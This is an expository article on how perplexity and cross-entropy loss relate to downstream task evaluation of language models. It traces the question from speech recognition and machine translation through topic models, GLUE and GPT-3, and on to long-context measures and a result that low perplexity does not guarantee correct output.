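# Downstream task evaluation versus perplexity and cross-entropy as measures of language models and of the tools used to interpret them

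## What do loss, perplexity and downstream evaluation measure?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers judge these models in two main ways. They can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and report the result as cross-entropy loss or perplexity. Or they can use downstream evaluation, which measures how well the model does tasks that people want done, such as answering questions or writing programs. Models that do better on one kind of measure often do better on the other, but not always, so anyone who builds or buys a model has to decide which to rely on.

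### From text prediction to assistant

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Most English tokens are whole words, but text in other languages is often split into more tokens. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the textbook's example, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

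In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text but may not follow instructions. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity.

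Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward correct responses. Developers usually report loss for the base model, but most users interact only with the post-trained model.

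### Loss and perplexity

For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N, the loss is the average negative log probability of the actual tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token i, given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the contribution grows large as the probability approaches 0. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, where one bit is about 0.693 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss L, which is e^L if L is in nats or 2^L if L is in bits.

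Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logs are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, with a mean of 1.386 nats. In bits they are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2. The perplexity is therefore 2² = 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The probability of the whole text gives the same perplexity, since 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4.

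Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record, treats them as equivalent. They look different on a chart, because a 0.1-nat fall in loss always cuts perplexity by about 9.5%, which is 9.5 points at a perplexity of 100 but less than 0.4 at a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chart shows the loss, labelled log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that this measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

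Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language with only three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity is only 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", but about 6.6 on a text with four blues and one red, more than twice the first model's. The textbook also compares three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On unseen articles, the model that ignores all earlier words has a perplexity of 962, the one that uses the previous word has 170, and the one that uses the previous two words has 109.

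### Entropy, divergence and compression

No model can bring its expected loss on real text down to zero, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Let p be the true distribution of the next token in some context, and q the model's distribution. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of the two, and it splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

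KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum turns the first line into the other two. H(p) is the entropy of the text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. Training changes only q, so it can reduce the divergence but doesn't change the entropy.

A horse-racing example in Jurafsky and Martin illustrates this. Before each race, a bettor sends a bookmaker the name of one of eight horses, chosen with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the last four. The entropy of the choice is 2 bits. A model that treats all eight horses as equally likely has a cross-entropy of 3 bits, so its divergence from the bettor's probabilities is 1 bit. Training could remove that 1 bit, but even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have a cross-entropy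 of 2 bits, because the probabilities don't determine which horse comes next.

The entropy of English, or of a company's code, is not known exactly, so we cannot tell from a loss of 1.386 nats how much room for improvement remains. Differences between models are easier to interpret. If two models predict the same text from the same context, the entropy term cancels, and the expected difference between their losses equals the difference between their divergences. Researchers estimate the cross-entropy from one long sample. The theorem that justifies this requires the statistics of the text to stay constant over time. Jurafsky and Martin note that natural language does not meet that condition, so the estimates are approximate.

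The horse race also shows why loss measures compression. The bettor could give every horse a three-digit binary code, which takes 3 bits per race. Using shorter codes for likelier winners brings the average down to 2 bits. The favorite gets 0, the next horse 10, the next 110, and so on up to six digits for the outsiders. Similarly, a suitable coding method can use a model's predictions to compress a text to a size very close to the model's total loss on that text in bits, not counting the space needed to store the model. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

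A bit saved in compression counts the same whether it comes from a key step in an argument or from a predictable comma. Common strings also make up much of any text. *Paloma* (2023), which presents a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, warns that frequent strings can obscure subtler differences elsewhere. As a supplement, it offers the average likelihood of each vocabulary item over all its occurrences.

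### When two perplexities can be compared

Perplexity depends on the text, so models can be compared only if they are measured on the same text. OpenAI measured 13 base models on one fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote for the evaluation organization METR. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports results on a different set of 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles, that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 used to monitor its training. Results on one of these sets can't be compared with results on the other.

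The models also need the same amount of context, because most tokens are easier to predict with more text before them. If a tester cuts a long file into separate chunks, the first tokens of each chunk have almost no text before them, and the loss goes up. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, a study of 18 models on program code, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) avoided this by moving an overlapping window along each file. Except at the start of a file, each scored token had up to the full allotted context.

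The test text must also be absent from the training data, or the model may have memorized it. This is hard for outsiders to guarantee. Kotti and colleagues chose code under GNU licenses because the developers of two model families, LLaMA and StarCoder 2, had documented that they left such code out of the relevant training data. They could not confirm whether the other models they used had been trained on it.

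The tokenizer causes the most trouble. Suppose the three-token text from before is 12 bytes long (a byte is the basic unit of stored text, one per plain English letter). The model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, which is a total loss of 6 bits. Now suppose a second tokenizer splits the same text into six tokens, and a model using it gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole text is still 1/64 and the total loss is still 6 bits, but the loss per token is now 1 bit instead of 2, and the perplexity is 2 instead of 4. The second model therefore looks far better, even though both models predict the text equally well.

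The usual remedy is to divide by something that does not depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token / ln 2)

Both models in the example score 6/12 = 0.5. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) bases such conversions on the observation that a text contains the same information however it is segmented. Dividing by the number of words works too, and the testing program described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports versions of both. The scores are still slightly inaccurate because the same sentence can usually be cut into tokens in several ways, and the tokenizer uses only one. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*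 (2022) points out that the model wastes some probability on the others, and that adding up the probabilities of them all is not feasible.

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, though many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a measure independent of the tokenizer should score them all alike. Their bits per byte equals the number of tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and on Hindi at only 504. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte before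 any training.

This is because developers build most tokenizers from data, by making common strings into single tokens, so the tokenizer already contains some knowledge of the language. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can give its best expected score only to the true distribution, score identical predictions identically, and score all untrained models the same. Bits per byte lacks the third property. It is still a sound measure of how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, and the 0.88-bit gap is between untrained models, so it does not estimate the advantage that remains after training. But a difference in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers does not measure the difference in what the models learned, so it matters whether the models on OpenAI's chart share a tokenizer.

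### Forms of downstream evaluation

Multiple-choice tests are the downstream evaluations most closely related to loss, because testers often score them from the same probabilities. MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including medicine and law. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe two standard ways to score such a test. In one, the prompt lists the options under letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the full answers, sometimes adjusted for length. For a question about which equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs, the first method uses the probability of "B" and the second uses that of "breathing mask". With both methods, only the ranking of the options affects the score. A right answer with a probability of 0.3, when no other option is above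 0.25, gets the same credit as one with 0.99, although its loss is 1.20 nats rather than 0.01.

In other evaluations, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the program compares the final number with the correct one. On programming benchmarks such as HumanEval, it runs the generated code against a set of tests. Many different solutions can pass, so a model can produce one that works even if it assigns low probability to the reference solution.

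Translation and conversation have no single right answer, so evaluators ask people to score individual responses or choose the better of two. This is slow and expensive, and Jurafsky and Martin report that developers now more often use another language model as the judge and compare its judgments with those of human experts on a small sample. Before that was possible, developers of translation systems mostly counted the words or tokens a machine's output shared with a human translation, although a good translation might share none of them. The count was a proxy measure, which means it was convenient to compute and they expected it to correlate with quality.

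Agent tasks are the closest to actual work. An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar, and act on the results. In one example from the textbook, an agent has to find out which devices control a certain piece of software. Its first search fails, so it tries a more specific name, reads the page it finds and gives the answer. An evaluator can score the final result regardless of the steps the agent took. The score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

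Older work on language processing distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic evaluation. An intrinsic measure, such as perplexity, assesses a model apart from any application. An extrinsic measure assesses how much the model improves an application. For instance, researchers might run a speech recognizer with each of two language models and compare the transcripts. Jurafsky and Martin call extrinsic evaluation the only way to know whether an improvement in the model will help with the task at hand. They recommend perplexity as a quick substitute whose results researchers should confirm on a real task where they can. Most modern benchmarks fall between the two. MMLU scores answers to questions rather than predictions of running text, but few people want a model just to answer MMLU questions, so it too is a proxy.

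Which measure to prefer therefore depends on the intended use and on who is judging. Pachocki wants a figure that rival developers can compare and that can inform shared safety standards. A hospital that needs discharge letters wants to know whether its doctors would sign the ones a model writes. Researchers face the same choice with sparse autoencoders, components trained to make a model's internal activity readable. Researchers long judged these components by how little they raised the model's loss.

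## Where did the preference for testing language models in use come from?

Perplexity and the first serious doubts about it both came from speech recognition. From the 1970s, many speech recognizers combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a candidate sentence matched the recorded sound, with a language model, which scored how likely the sentence was as text. Researchers judged the whole system by its word error rate, which is the number of words it replaced, dropped or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the transcript has one wrong and one missing, the rate is 20%.

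### A shortcut for speech recognition

Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker introduced perplexity in 1977, in *Perplexity—a Measure of the Difficulty of Speech Recognition Tasks*, to compare tasks rather than models. At the time, laboratories tested recognizers on restricted languages and described the difficulty by the size of the vocabulary or by how many words the grammar allowed at each point. Jelinek and colleagues gave counterexamples to both measures. Suppose a grammar allows 100 words at some point, but one of them occurs 99% of the time and the others share the remaining 1% equally. The next word is rarely in doubt, so the perplexity there is only about 1.1.

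*Performance vs. Perplexity* compares standard speech tasks, and its figures show why vocabulary size was a poor guide to a task's difficulty. A task built on air travel inquiries had 1,800 words but a perplexity of 12, while another, called Resource Management, had 1,000 words and a perplexity of 60. Yet recognizers got about 4% of words wrong on both. On conversational speech, with a perplexity of 100 to 150, they got 30% wrong, twice the rate for *Wall Street Journal* text with a perplexity of 200 to 250. The paper also gives a formula from William Fisher of the US standards agency NIST, in which the percentage of errors is about −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity). For Resource Management, the formula gives 26%, more than six times the listed rate. When tasks differ, how clearly people speak and how alike the likely words sound can affect the error rate more than perplexity does.

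Researchers also used perplexity to compare language models on a single task, where the speech stays the same, which saved a lot of work. They needed only the language model and some text, whereas measuring word errors required recordings with careful transcripts, a trained acoustic model and a program to search through candidate sentences, and they had to retune the system for each new language model. Klakow and Peters (2002), in *Testing the Correlation of Word Error Rate and Perplexity*, also pointed out that some parts of training, such as sorting words into classes, have explicit formulas for minimizing perplexity but none for minimizing word errors.

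### Did lower perplexity mean fewer word errors?

By the late 1990s, several groups had built language models with much lower perplexity that barely improved speech recognition. Weng, Stolcke and Sankar (1997), in *Hub4 language modeling using domain interpolation and data*, combined models trained on broadcast news, business news and telephone conversations. Perplexity was 20% lower than with a model trained on broadcast news alone, but the word error rate was only 1.8% lower.

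Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer (1997) studied a similar case in *Analyzing and Predicting Language Model Improvements*. To transcribe telephone conversations, they added newspaper and broadcast text to the language model's small set of conversational transcripts. Perplexity was often a poor guide to whether the extra text helped. They attributed this to perplexity not accounting for which words sound alike or for the mistakes a recognizer makes in its search. They then built a predictor from local changes in the language model's scores, and its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual differences in performance. However, the predictor worked for a given recognizer, so it lacked much of the generality that made perplexity attractive.

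The broadest of these tests was *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* by Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), who built more than thirty varied language models. Among n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few, perplexity tracked a speech recognizer's word error rate very closely as long as the training text came from the same domain as the test. It did much worse when they included other kinds of model. They tried two replacements, one that extended perplexity with information it leaves out and one that imitated a recognizer by generating artificial sets of competing transcripts. Both predicted errors better than perplexity for the wider range of models, but they concluded that neither was accurate enough to replace running the recognizer.

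A language model can predict the correct word better and still make a speech recognizer choose the wrong one. Suppose a speaker says "two", which sounds just like "too". One model gives "two" a probability of 0.02 in that context and "too" 0.001, while another gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The second model has the lower loss on "two", but it leads the recognizer to write "too". *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) gives this as the probable main reason for the poor correlation between perplexity and recognition accuracy, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, whereas a recognizer has to choose between rival transcripts. For the same reason, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf's *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (1999) compared each correct word's score with the highest score any word received in the same context.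 In two experiments, this measure had correlations of 0.82 and 0.81 with word accuracy, while perplexity's correlations had magnitudes of only 0.36 and 0.59.

Klakow and Peters came to perplexity's defense. They proposed that the two measures follow a power law,

word error rate = b × (perplexity)^a

where a and b depend on the recognizer and the task. They also estimated the uncertainty in their measurements, since a small test set can make a good relationship look erratic. Once they allowed for that, they found no evidence against the power law. This is weaker than showing that it holds for every kind of model, but it did mean that some of the apparent exceptions could be noise.

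The exponent a is usually small, so a large drop in perplexity can bring only a modest gain, even when the relationship is reliable. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) combined nearly every known improvement to n-gram models, which cut perplexity by 38% and word errors by 8.9% on 284 million words of business news. Goodman noted that one of the techniques, the cache, tended to help perplexity much more than recognition. A cache raises the probability of words that have appeared recently. In a perplexity test those words are always correct, but a recognizer has only its own transcript, so a cache can make it repeat a mistake. Goodman still preferred perplexity for this work, partly because the better-correlated alternatives usually needed tuning to a particular recognizer.

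*Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) again found a strong correlation among n-gram models of different sizes with the same vocabulary and training text. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested the power law on neural recognizers. On English audiobooks, the exponent a was 0.267 for language models with a perplexity below 50, so halving perplexity would cut word errors by about 17%. Above 50, a was 0.092, and the cut would be about 6%. On spontaneous Spanish speech, a was 0.046 even for the better language models, or about 3% fewer errors for each halving.

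Zeineldeen and colleagues suggest that the Spanish figure is low because the recognizer had already learned much of what the language model could add. The language model's training text was about 80 times as large as the recognizer's training transcripts for the audiobooks, but only about 6 times as large for Spanish. In another experiment, they kept the same language model and only made its probabilities more or less even. Perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, but the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87% after they retuned the language model's weight in the recognizer. The change in probabilities kept the candidate words in the same order at each step, and retuning the weight could compensate for most of it.

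### Stupid backoff

Machine translation gave researchers another reason to test models in use, because a language model could be useful there without having a perplexity. Statistical translation systems of the 2000s combined a component that scored how well an English sentence matched the foreign original with a language model that scored the English. Most of these language models were n-gram models built from counts, and counts alone give a probability of zero to any sequence missing from the training text. In Goodman's example, the training text contains "party on" 20 times but never "party on Tuesday", so a model based only on counts would give "Tuesday" a probability of zero after "party on".

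The usual solution, called smoothing, takes some probability from continuations that occurred in training and shares it among those that did not. The best methods, such as Kneser–Ney smoothing, do this carefully so that the probabilities still add up to one. That takes a lot of computation when the counts come from a large part of the web. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, replaced it with a much cruder rule they called "stupid backoff":

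S(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context), if the sequence occurred in training

S(word | context) = 0.4 × S(word | context without its first word), if it did not

If "party on Tuesday" never occurred, the model looks up how often "Tuesday" follows "on" and multiplies that by 0.4. The resulting scores are not probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. The scores of the words that did follow "party on" already add up to 1, since the model doesn't reduce them to leave room for other words. If the words that never followed "party on" make up 75% of what follows "on", they add another 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, for a total of 1.3.

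Perplexity makes sense only if the scores for all possible next words add up to one, so that a model can raise one word's probability only by lowering others. Without that limit, Brants and colleagues could have improved their model's perplexity by changing the 0.4 in its scoring formula to 0.9, though the model would have learned nothing. A translation system doesn't need the limit, because it only compares the scores of candidate sentences. Brants and colleagues therefore judged their models by BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with human translations.

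By that test, stupid backoff approached the quality of Kneser–Ney smoothing as the training data grew. It was also faster to build. Using 400 machines, Brants and colleagues could build a stupid backoff model on 31 billion tokens in 8 hours, compared with two days for Kneser–Ney. The largest stupid backoff model used about 2 trillion tokens and contained 300 billion n-grams. Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, reported that translation kept improving by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the data, even at that size. In a patent application on the method, Brants and colleagues also proposed choosing the multipliers to maximize translation quality directly.

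This showed that requiring every model to have a perplexity would exclude some good ones, though not that perplexity ranked ordinary probabilistic models wrongly. *perplexity versus error rate for language modeling* (2014), a post on a language-processing blog, made the argument explicitly. It argued that probabilities had once been essential because designers derived their systems from the laws of probability, but that designers had since found that adding up the components' scores with tuned weights worked better in practice. The post called it unfortunate that methods without probabilities could not compete in language modeling, and cited a speech recognition study that had reported word error rate instead of perplexity.

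### Reading tea leaves

In the cases so far, people wanted language models to help a machine choose words. Researchers used topic models to help people understand large collections of documents. Without being given labels, a topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. An article about a stadium's finances might draw on one topic with words like "team" and "season" and another with "tax" and "budget". Researchers usually compared topic models by the probability they gave to held-out documents, which amounts to comparing their loss. They assumed that the topics would make sense to readers.

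Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. They then gave two tests to people recruited online.

The word-intrusion test measured whether a topic was coherent. Participants saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words in a topic, and the sixth was an intruder, improbable in that topic. The intruder was also a probable word in another topic, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people would pick "apple". If the topic had no clear theme, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they could only guess. The score was the share of participants who found the intruder.

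The topic-intrusion test measured whether the model had assigned sensible topics to a document. Participants read the title and opening of an article and saw four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the topics to which the model had given the largest shares of the article, and participants had to pick out the fourth, to which it had given a small share. A wrong choice counted more heavily against the model if the chosen topic had a large share, because the model's output then differed more from the reader's judgment.

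The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, generally predicted held-out documents best, but people found its topics the hardest to interpret. Increasing the number of topics also tended to improve prediction, but people found the intruders less often. Finer topics can capture real patterns in word use that don't form a theme readers would recognize. Chang and colleagues advised developers to evaluate topic models on real-world tasks rather than optimize measures based on likelihood.

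The study compared only a few models, whose held-out scores were fairly close, so it doesn't establish that better prediction generally makes topics harder to understand. But it did refute the assumption that researchers could skip asking people. Lower perplexity had usually helped in the speech studies, if only a little, whereas in this study the models that predicted better often produced topics that were harder to understand.

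### From single tasks to task suites

Speech recognition, translation and document browsing each had their own tests. In the late 2010s, developers began to train one model on general text and then adapt it to many tasks, so they wanted a common way to compare these models. GLUE, introduced by Wang, Singh and colleagues in 2018, combined nine tests of English understanding into an average score. They included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another. GLUE could score any system that could process a sentence or a pair of sentences, even one that did not assign probabilities to text.

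This mattered almost immediately because Google's BERT, one of the first models to do well on GLUE, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides rather than to predict the next token, so it had no perplexity in the usual sense. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points above the previous best. Task scores were also easier to compare. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* notes that 90% accuracy beats 60% on the same test however the two models were trained, which is not true of perplexity, though it also describes perplexity as extremely useful during training.

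Developers usually trained a separate copy of a model on labeled examples for each GLUE task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) removed that step in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They put a description of the task in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 solved examples, and had the model continue the text with its weights unchanged. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the factual questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A new task needed only a new prompt, so the researchers could test one model on dozens of datasets.

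"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reported loss, which generally improved along with task scores across eight model sizes. On the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of newspaper text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with a previous best of 35.8 for models not trained on that collection. The paper left out several other standard perplexity tests because GPT-3's training data contained much or all of their text. The Penn Tree Bank was usable because it predated the modern web.

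## Why can a model with lower loss do worse at a task?

The larger versions of GPT-3 generally had both lower loss and better task scores, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them may have little to do with the task.

### Averaging hides the tokens that matter

Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them give the answer to a question. Model A has a loss of 0.2 nats on each of the ten answer tokens and 2.00 on each of the other 990. Model B has a loss of 1.2 on each answer token and 1.98 on each of the others.

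Mean loss of A = (990 × 2.00 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 1.982

Mean loss of B = (990 × 1.98 + 10 × 1.2) / 1,000 = 1.972

By this measure B is the better model. But to give the answer, a model has to produce all ten tokens. The probability of an answer with k tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the answer so far:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ = e^−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ)

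Here ℓᵢ = −ln pᵢ is the loss on token i. For A the ten losses add up to 2, so it would give the full answer with probability e^−2, or about once in seven attempts. For B they add up to 12, so the probability is e^−12, or about once in 163,000 attempts. B still has the lower mean loss, because the answer tokens make up only 1% of the text. Its extra loss of one nat on each of them raises the mean by 0.01, while its advantage of 0.02 on each of the other tokens lowers the mean by almost 0.02.

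The effect grows with the length of the answer. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of getting a 100-token answer entirely right. At 0.999 per token, the chance is 90%, although the loss per token is only 0.009 nats lower. This is one reason an ability can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually.

The product rule assumes that the software draws each token at random from the model's distribution. If the software always takes the most probable token, B could still succeed, because B gives each answer token a probability of 0.30 and every alternative might be less probable. If several wordings are correct, the probability of a correct answer is the sum of their probabilities.

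Perplexity over a whole text can also favor the right option for reasons unrelated to the task. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt correctly labels "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as ambiguous and the same sentence with "who had" in place of "with" as clear. The second prompt swaps the two sentences. A model passes if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. If it passes for the expected reason, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the few words that distinguish the sentences. On tests of pronoun agreement and of whether a noun fits a verb that needs a living subject, those words accounted for at most half of the difference, and their share did not correlate with the models' accuracy. Some of the difference naturally falls on other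 words, because changing a word also changes the predictions for the words after it. But in a control test with lists of nonsense words, the one real word accounted for most of the difference.

### Long contexts

Averaging loss over tokens is especially misleading when a model has to use information from much earlier in a text. Many developers supported claims that their models had context windows of 32,000 tokens or more by showing that perplexity stayed low at that length. According to *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, a short paper from 2024, low perplexity may show only that the model uses nearby text well.

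Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, investigated which tokens were responsible for the mismatch between perplexity and task accuracy. In one benchmark, LongEval, the prompt has many lines, each pairing a label with a number, and the model has to recall the number for one label. Most of the expected reply repeats the question's wording, and only the number depends on a distant line in the prompt. For two models tested at a range of prompt lengths, perplexity on the number closely followed accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply had almost no relation to it.

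In ordinary text, nobody has marked the tokens that depend on distant information. To find them, Fang and colleagues had a strong model predict each token twice, once with the full context and once with only the last 4,096 tokens:

gain = ln p(token | full context) − ln p(token | short context)

Fang and colleagues counted a token as key if its gain was above 2, meaning that the full context made it more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Its probability with the full context also had to be above e^−2 ≈ 0.135, which excluded tokens that were hard to predict either way. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2. LongPPL is their name for perplexity computed on key tokens alone. They compared LongPPL and ordinary perplexity with the scores of various models on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, since lower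 perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure on government reports | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

They also trained models with extra weight on tokens that the long context made easier to predict. After 200 training steps on books, a version of Llama 2 7B scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after training with the ordinary loss. This supports the view that these tokens matter for the task and do not merely correlate with it. But on LongBench, which contains mainly real-world tasks such as summarization and answering questions about documents, the gain was never more than 2.7 points.

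Distant text helps predict more than a few tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context length made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. Both results can be true if many tokens gain a little and a few gain a lot, since ordinary perplexity averages over both groups.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skipped documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL scores sometimes jumped to extremely large values. LongPPL also has no advantage on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for judging styles of written-out reasoning with Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, and two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62.

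### Confidence without correctness

A model can even have almost no loss on an output that is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a simple task in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it exactly. They make four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and it represents the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness. Most methods in common use do.
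- The software always picks the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.
- Numerical safeguards keep every probability above some tiny minimum.
- There is an infinite string α whose beginning the model copies correctly at any length, and it gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

Then for any ε > 0 and every large enough length N, there is a string β of N bits that the model copies wrongly even though

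loss on β < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

If the model assigns probability 1 to every bit of α, then γ = 0 and the loss on these wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof relies on a 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues. It shows that such a Transformer gives nearly the same output for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. The string β is α with one bit flipped. In a very long string, one bit is a negligible fraction, so the model responds to β by writing α and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it has a fixed maximum, and averaging divides it by N. For example, a model might give the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 13.8 nats, and have a loss of 0.001 on every other bit. At a length of 10,000 bits, its mean loss is about 0.0024 nats and its perplexity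 is 1.002, even though the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues add that the same averaging shrinks the training signal from β toward zero, which makes the mistake hard to correct by further training.

They then looked for the effect in practice, with α as a string of zeros and β as the same string with a final 1. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, and a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits. As the strings got longer, the probability both models gave the final 1 fell sharply, while their losses on the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

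The theorem establishes that such strings exist, but not how often anything like them occurs in ordinary use. It also concerns a single model, whereas people mostly use loss to choose between models. For that case, Veličković and colleagues analyze a simpler problem with two possible answers. The model is right in a fraction a of cases and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, so

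loss = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Three imaginary models show what can happen:

| Accuracy | Probability given to the chosen answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 |

The least accurate model has the lowest loss. The most accurate one is underconfident, so even its correct answers add substantially to its loss. The model with 85% accuracy is overconfident and incurs a loss of 4.6 nats on each mistake. At that level of confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the 80% model's loss. Veličković and colleagues plot iso-perplexity curves, which show the combinations of confidence and accuracy that give the same loss. As confidence approaches certainty, the accuracy needed to stay on the curve approaches 100%.

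The ranking reverses because the models' confidence does not match their accuracy. If each model in the table gave its chosen answer a probability equal to its accuracy, the losses would be 0.325, 0.423 and 0.500, and the more accurate models would have the lower losses. Accuracy is the better measure if only the chosen answer matters, but a penalty for overconfidence can be useful when people act on the probabilities. A doctor, for example, might reasonably prefer a model that is 80% accurate and gives probabilities to match over one that is 85% accurate but always says it is nearly certain.

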